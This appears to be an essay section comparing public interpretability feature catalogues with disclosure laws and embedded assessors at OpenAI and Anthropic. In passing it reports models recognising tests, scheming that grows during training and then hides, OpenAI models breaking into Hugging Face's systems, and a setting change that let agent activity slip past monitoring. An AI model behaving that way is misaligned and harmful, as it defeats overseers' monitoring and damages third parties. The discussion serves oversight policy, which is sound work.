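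In the reply most relevant to an atlas, a commenter quoted the writer 1a3orn, who argued that people who favour secrecy imagine interpretability as a search for one big insight. 1a3orn's point was that it also produces tools, and "technology becomes good because it is used". On this view, thousands of users improve a tool by finding faults and making small changes. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then examine their own models fairly easily. A shared atlas is meant to allow this, but the earlier arrival is worth accepting only if people use the atlas to find faults, and the audits so far give limited evidence that they would.

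*Interpretability externalities case study* discusses a real example, H3, a language model design whose paper cited Anthropic's research on induction heads, a mechanism that helps models continue patterns in text. For a text of n tokens, standard attention needs computation proportional to n², while H3 needs computation proportional to n log n. If a text grows from 1,024 tokens to 65,536, the computation rises about 4,100-fold for attention but only about 100-fold for H3. A later design called Hyena built on H3 and drew on the same research.

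Chan replied that, as far as he knew, no advance inspired by interpretability had contributed to the best models of the time. He also warned against taking too much comfort from this, because few new designs of any kind last and a single successful one could have a large effect. Another participant thought that research on a model's values was safer to publish than general exploration, since general findings were more likely to help capabilities. An atlas is about as general as interpretability research gets, so this argument counts against publishing one.

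*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* makes a more confident case that interpretability improves models. It argues that sustained study of attention mechanisms has led to many fundamental improvements, although much of that work was informal and quite unlike a feature catalogue.

The most direct evidence about catalogues comes from the Qwen Team's use of repetition features in reinforcement learning. The three models trained this way repeated themselves less, and their scores on a multilingual maths test rose by 2.3 to 5.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning changed them by between −0.3 and 1.1 points. But all three models became slightly worse at following instructions, and results on other tests were mixed. The features helped the team fix a known fault but didn't improve the models' performance across all the tests.

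Other companies can't use the Qwen features directly in their own models, but they can reuse the training method, which the Qwen Team described in detail. An atlas standard could require developers to publish the features and evidence about them, but not to explain how they used the features to improve their products.

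## Disclosure law and embedded assessors: the alternatives to publication

A developer that thinks a public atlas is too risky can still report to regulators or let selected outsiders examine its model. Several laws already require developers to explain how they manage risk, and in late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to have outside evaluators work in their offices. A public atlas is worth its drawbacks only if it adds something to these arrangements.

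### What developers already have to disclose

The main laws on frontier AI mostly require safety procedures and risk reports, which a developer can write without describing its model's internals. None of these laws requires a feature catalogue.

California's SB 53, a typical disclosure law, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model. It also covers models that a company uses only internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research group GovAI, explains that developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public may never see these summaries.

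New York's RAISE Act also concerns safety plans and incident reports. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does more for outside scrutiny, because it commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test their models. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. Such an auditor could confirm that a company had published its framework without learning anything about the model's features.

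In 2025 Anthropic proposed transparency rules that would require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and a system card for each model, but not an interpretability atlas. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the same year, comes closer. Amodei hoped that researchers would eventually be able to give a model something like a brain scan, and suggested that companies should have to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies would then have to say which methods they used, or that they used none, but not necessarily what they found.

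Scorecards put some pressure on developers too. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, gives OpenAI a 0 for disclosing how it acquires training data. OpenAI's answer listed broad sources (public information, partners, users and human trainers) but not methods. An atlas standard would need equally strict graders, because developers could also fill a field with an uninformative label such as "high density, focus, risk".

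The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it had worked with a range of external testers. A developer can therefore improve its standing by inviting in outside evaluators, without publishing any features.

### How much an evaluator can see

Evaluators with the least access send prompts to a model and read its answers, as customers do. For example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had a little more access when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It could also use a version without the usual safeguards and read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering. Neither level of access shows what happens inside the model. That requires white-box access, which can include the model's activations, its weights, or permission to retrain it.

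An embedded assessor works inside the company and can question staff, read internal documents and test the systems that surround the model. The role doesn't necessarily include white-box access to the model. Charnock and colleagues recommend white-box access for alignment assessments, specifically to checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. But they point out that a developer can easily offer checkpoints through an ordinary API, which normally returns no activations. An agreement that promises "access to checkpoints" therefore does not guarantee that the assessor can look inside them.

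The paper's lists of evidence for assessors include training environments, agent logs and monitoring records, but no feature dictionaries. An assessor with access to activations and enough computing power could train a dictionary, but this would take up much of a short assessment. Checking the developer's dictionary would be quicker, so that dictionary could be useful even if only assessors saw it.

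### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on the parts of OpenAI's announcement that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | Task | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with researchers |
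| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs, and help with alignment | The model's internals |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment would test its monitors | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents |

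Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They plan two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

The rule on staff interviews is stricter. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that the company trained a model to suppress features linked to recognizing tests. This would matter a great deal to anyone relying on those features, but Apollo could publish it only after finding the training records or getting OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain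 how that limited its conclusions.

Some delay is also likely. In September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The November protocols provide for "responsible disclosure periods". A delay makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could exploit, such as a way past a monitor. It is harder to justify for a misleading safety claim, because customers and regulators may rely on the claim in the meantime.

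Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. The nonprofit's staff will have six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI must approve the people involved and can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

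The most serious restriction is that Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but cannot publish results about it. If the assessors found a worrying behaviour only in that model, the committee would learn of it but the public would not.

### Goodfire's position

Goodfire is the only one of the four whose task centres on the model's internals, so its work is the closest to building or checking an atlas. According to OpenAI's announcement, the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will publish some of them as the work progresses.

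This could easily make OpenAI's models safer. Researchers who notice an odd feature during a training run can look for the cause while there is still time to change the training, whereas readers of a public atlas would normally see the feature only after release. But the arrangement is a weak form of outside scrutiny. Mowshowitz says it looks a lot like contract work, and OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire raises further doubts about Goodfire's independence. Anthropic has also backed Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, but its ties to both developers make it an awkward choice to certify either one's catalogue.

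### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic had announced its own arrangement a month earlier in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company equipment, workspace, and what Anthropic calls "employee-like access". According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), METR will publish its risk assessments and Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. The company can still require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

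This clearly improves on METR's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol, under which OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. It also looks broader than OpenAI's new pilots, which give each assessor a defined task.

But removing evidence can weaken a report almost as much as a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers knew this evidence existed but could not see it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

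Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have read it differently, so publishing it would have been especially useful. A report on features might need lighter redactions than one on the speed of a company's research, which is an unusually sensitive subject. But an assessment of a feature dictionary might depend on private training text, which the company would also want to withhold.

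METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Any assessor of a private catalogue should insist on the same right.

### The case for working inside the company

Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore shows the material to evaluators, who report their evidence and conclusions to the public.

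Assessors can also find faults in a company's software, which even a perfect atlas of its model's features would miss. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitored its internal AI agents. As Charnock and colleagues report, METR found that changing one software setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, which made monitoring much less likely. METR thought this would have been very hard to spot without knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

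Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model comes too late, because a model can cause harm inside the company long before release. It also argues that many risks depend on the company's procedures and that a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. An interpretability atlas might help with the last problem by revealing features the model uses to recognize tests, but an atlas of only the released model would not address the other two.

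A public catalogue that covered only the final model could miss changes that happened during training. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the model mentioned that it might be being tested in 2% of cases at the start of one training stage and in over 20% by the end. They warn that scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another goal, can increase during training and then become hidden. An assessor with access to intermediate checkpoints could trace when this happened and examine the training data from that period. A public catalogue could help trace such changes only if the developer published entries for several checkpoints, which would multiply the cost.

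Working on site is safer than some kinds of remote access. If a developer lets evaluators read activations over the internet, somebody who steals an evaluator's login details might be able to take the weights or remove safety controls. Using company computers in a locked room reduces this danger. But working on site also gives evaluators more opportunities to overhear trade secrets, so Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators away from unrelated work and making them wait before joining a competitor.

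### The criticism that access is too narrow

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give independent evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Transluce agrees, saying its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because they are voluntary and OpenAI chose credible partners, but argues that they don't meet Altman's commitment.

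OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details. For now, the criticism seems right about the promise. An employee who noticed something strange could usually ask a colleague for another dataset, but Transluce has to ask OpenAI and has only six weeks to get an answer and use the data.

Such limits affected the results of an earlier investigation. In July and August 2026, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluators could not query the model involved, and they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which cost roughly $400,000 and were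 often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues want assessors to be present continuously and to publish detailed reports at least every three months. Developers could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or, in the worst cases, to the government. These recommendations would fix many of the pilots' weaknesses, but they require enough evaluators. Few organizations can do this work, and people posted permanently to one developer aren't available to check another.

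### Confidential access and a public catalogue compared

An embedded assessor can examine a model in far more depth than a catalogue allows. A catalogue contains the results of the developer's analysis, while an assessor may be able to check that analysis by examining the training data and the model itself and by talking to staff. In Anthropic's hidden-objective audit, the training text was often more revealing than the features, and a developer is unlikely to publish all of that text.

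A published catalogue can reach far more people than a team of embedded assessors. Six assessors who each read 100 feature entries a day for 80 working days would read 48,000, or 0.4% of the roughly 12 million live features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary. That is more than enough to estimate how many labels are good, but it could easily miss a single strange feature that only a virologist or a speaker of Amharic would recognize as important. AI agents can read much faster than people, though they may overlook the same things as the models that wrote the labels.

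Wider access also changes who examines the material. Community members noticed that neurons in the fly brain map were on the wrong side. A developer choosing six assessors for their knowledge of AI might not think to invite the person who would spot the equivalent mistake in a model catalogue.

Neither embedded assessment nor publication is fully independent of the developer. Developers decide which assessors to admit, and assessors may soften their findings if they hope to be invited back. Anyone can read a published atlas, but it shows only the layers, features and examples that the developer has chosen. An assessor could check that choice by asking for a layer the developer had left out, which is one of the strongest reasons to have both.

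Confidential findings are hard to repeat. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, considers repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise important alongside access. Another team can repeat an embedded assessor's experiment only if the developer lets it in and has kept the same model and software. Monitoring systems change so often that even the original assessor might get a different answer a few months later. A published catalogue is much easier to check repeatedly, but only on questions that readers can answer from its files. If the model is closed, they can't test whether a feature activates on a new passage.

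Confidential access is more secure than publication for activations, live steering and private text, which are risky to offer widely. Its advantage is much smaller for labels and examples drawn from public text. A developer that has arranged confidential access for assessors could still publish those labels and examples without giving outsiders any control over the model.

### Forms of release in between

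A developer could delay publication, giving its catalogue to assessors immediately and to the public a year later. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model, so the catalogue would reveal less about its current products and monitors. Stolen weights could still be dangerous after a year, so the developer might have to hold back decoder vectors for longer.

The delay would also make the catalogue less useful, because most customers would have stopped using the model by then. Outsiders could still test the claims the developer made while the model was on sale. To make this test fair, the developer should publish a checksum of the complete catalogue on the day the model comes out. Anyone could then confirm that the files released a year later were the originals, with no embarrassing features removed. The catalogue's release date should also be fixed from the start, and any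 extension should require an assessor's approval.

A **portal for registered researchers** would keep the model and dictionary on the developer's computers. An approved researcher would submit text and request a few features, and the portal would return how strongly each one activated. This would allow the test that Aizi wanted to run on Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature.

This kind of controlled access has precedents. Charnock and colleagues describe secure environments for health and statistical data, where staff screen material before it leaves. In patent cases, the other side's experts may read a company's source code on secured computers, but they can't take copies away and every inspection is logged. A portal could similarly log queries and limit their number.

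A research portal would still carry the risks of any live service, such as theft of a researcher's login. An embedded assessor could confirm that the portal ran the same model the developer sells by comparing the two sets of weights inside the company. An independent body should decide who can register, since a developer might find reasons to turn away its critics.

With **a public summary checked by an assessor**, the developer would publish figures about its catalogue, and perhaps some entries, while an assessor examined the full catalogue in private. This form requires the fewest changes of the three because Anthropic and OpenAI already have agreements with assessors who publish reports.

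The value of an embedded assessor would depend on how specific the assessor's statement was. Charnock and colleagues warn that announcing only that a review took place could create a false sense of security. It might be more useful for the assessor to report, to take an invented example, that it had drawn 1,000 entries at random from a dictionary of 10 million features, tested their labels on new text and found that 620 passed. Readers could then infer that roughly 59% to 65% of all the labels would pass the same test. The assessor could also disclose which layers it had chosen to check, whether the developer had refused any requests, and how many safety-relevant features were missing from the public version.

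The assessor should describe each missing group in general terms, such as "40 features related to biological weapons, withheld for security", and say whether it agreed with the reason. The assessor should not accept a clause that lets the developer block the statement after seeing the results. Charnock and colleagues mention such clauses as a way to persuade reluctant companies to take part, but a developer with a poor catalogue would be most likely to use one.
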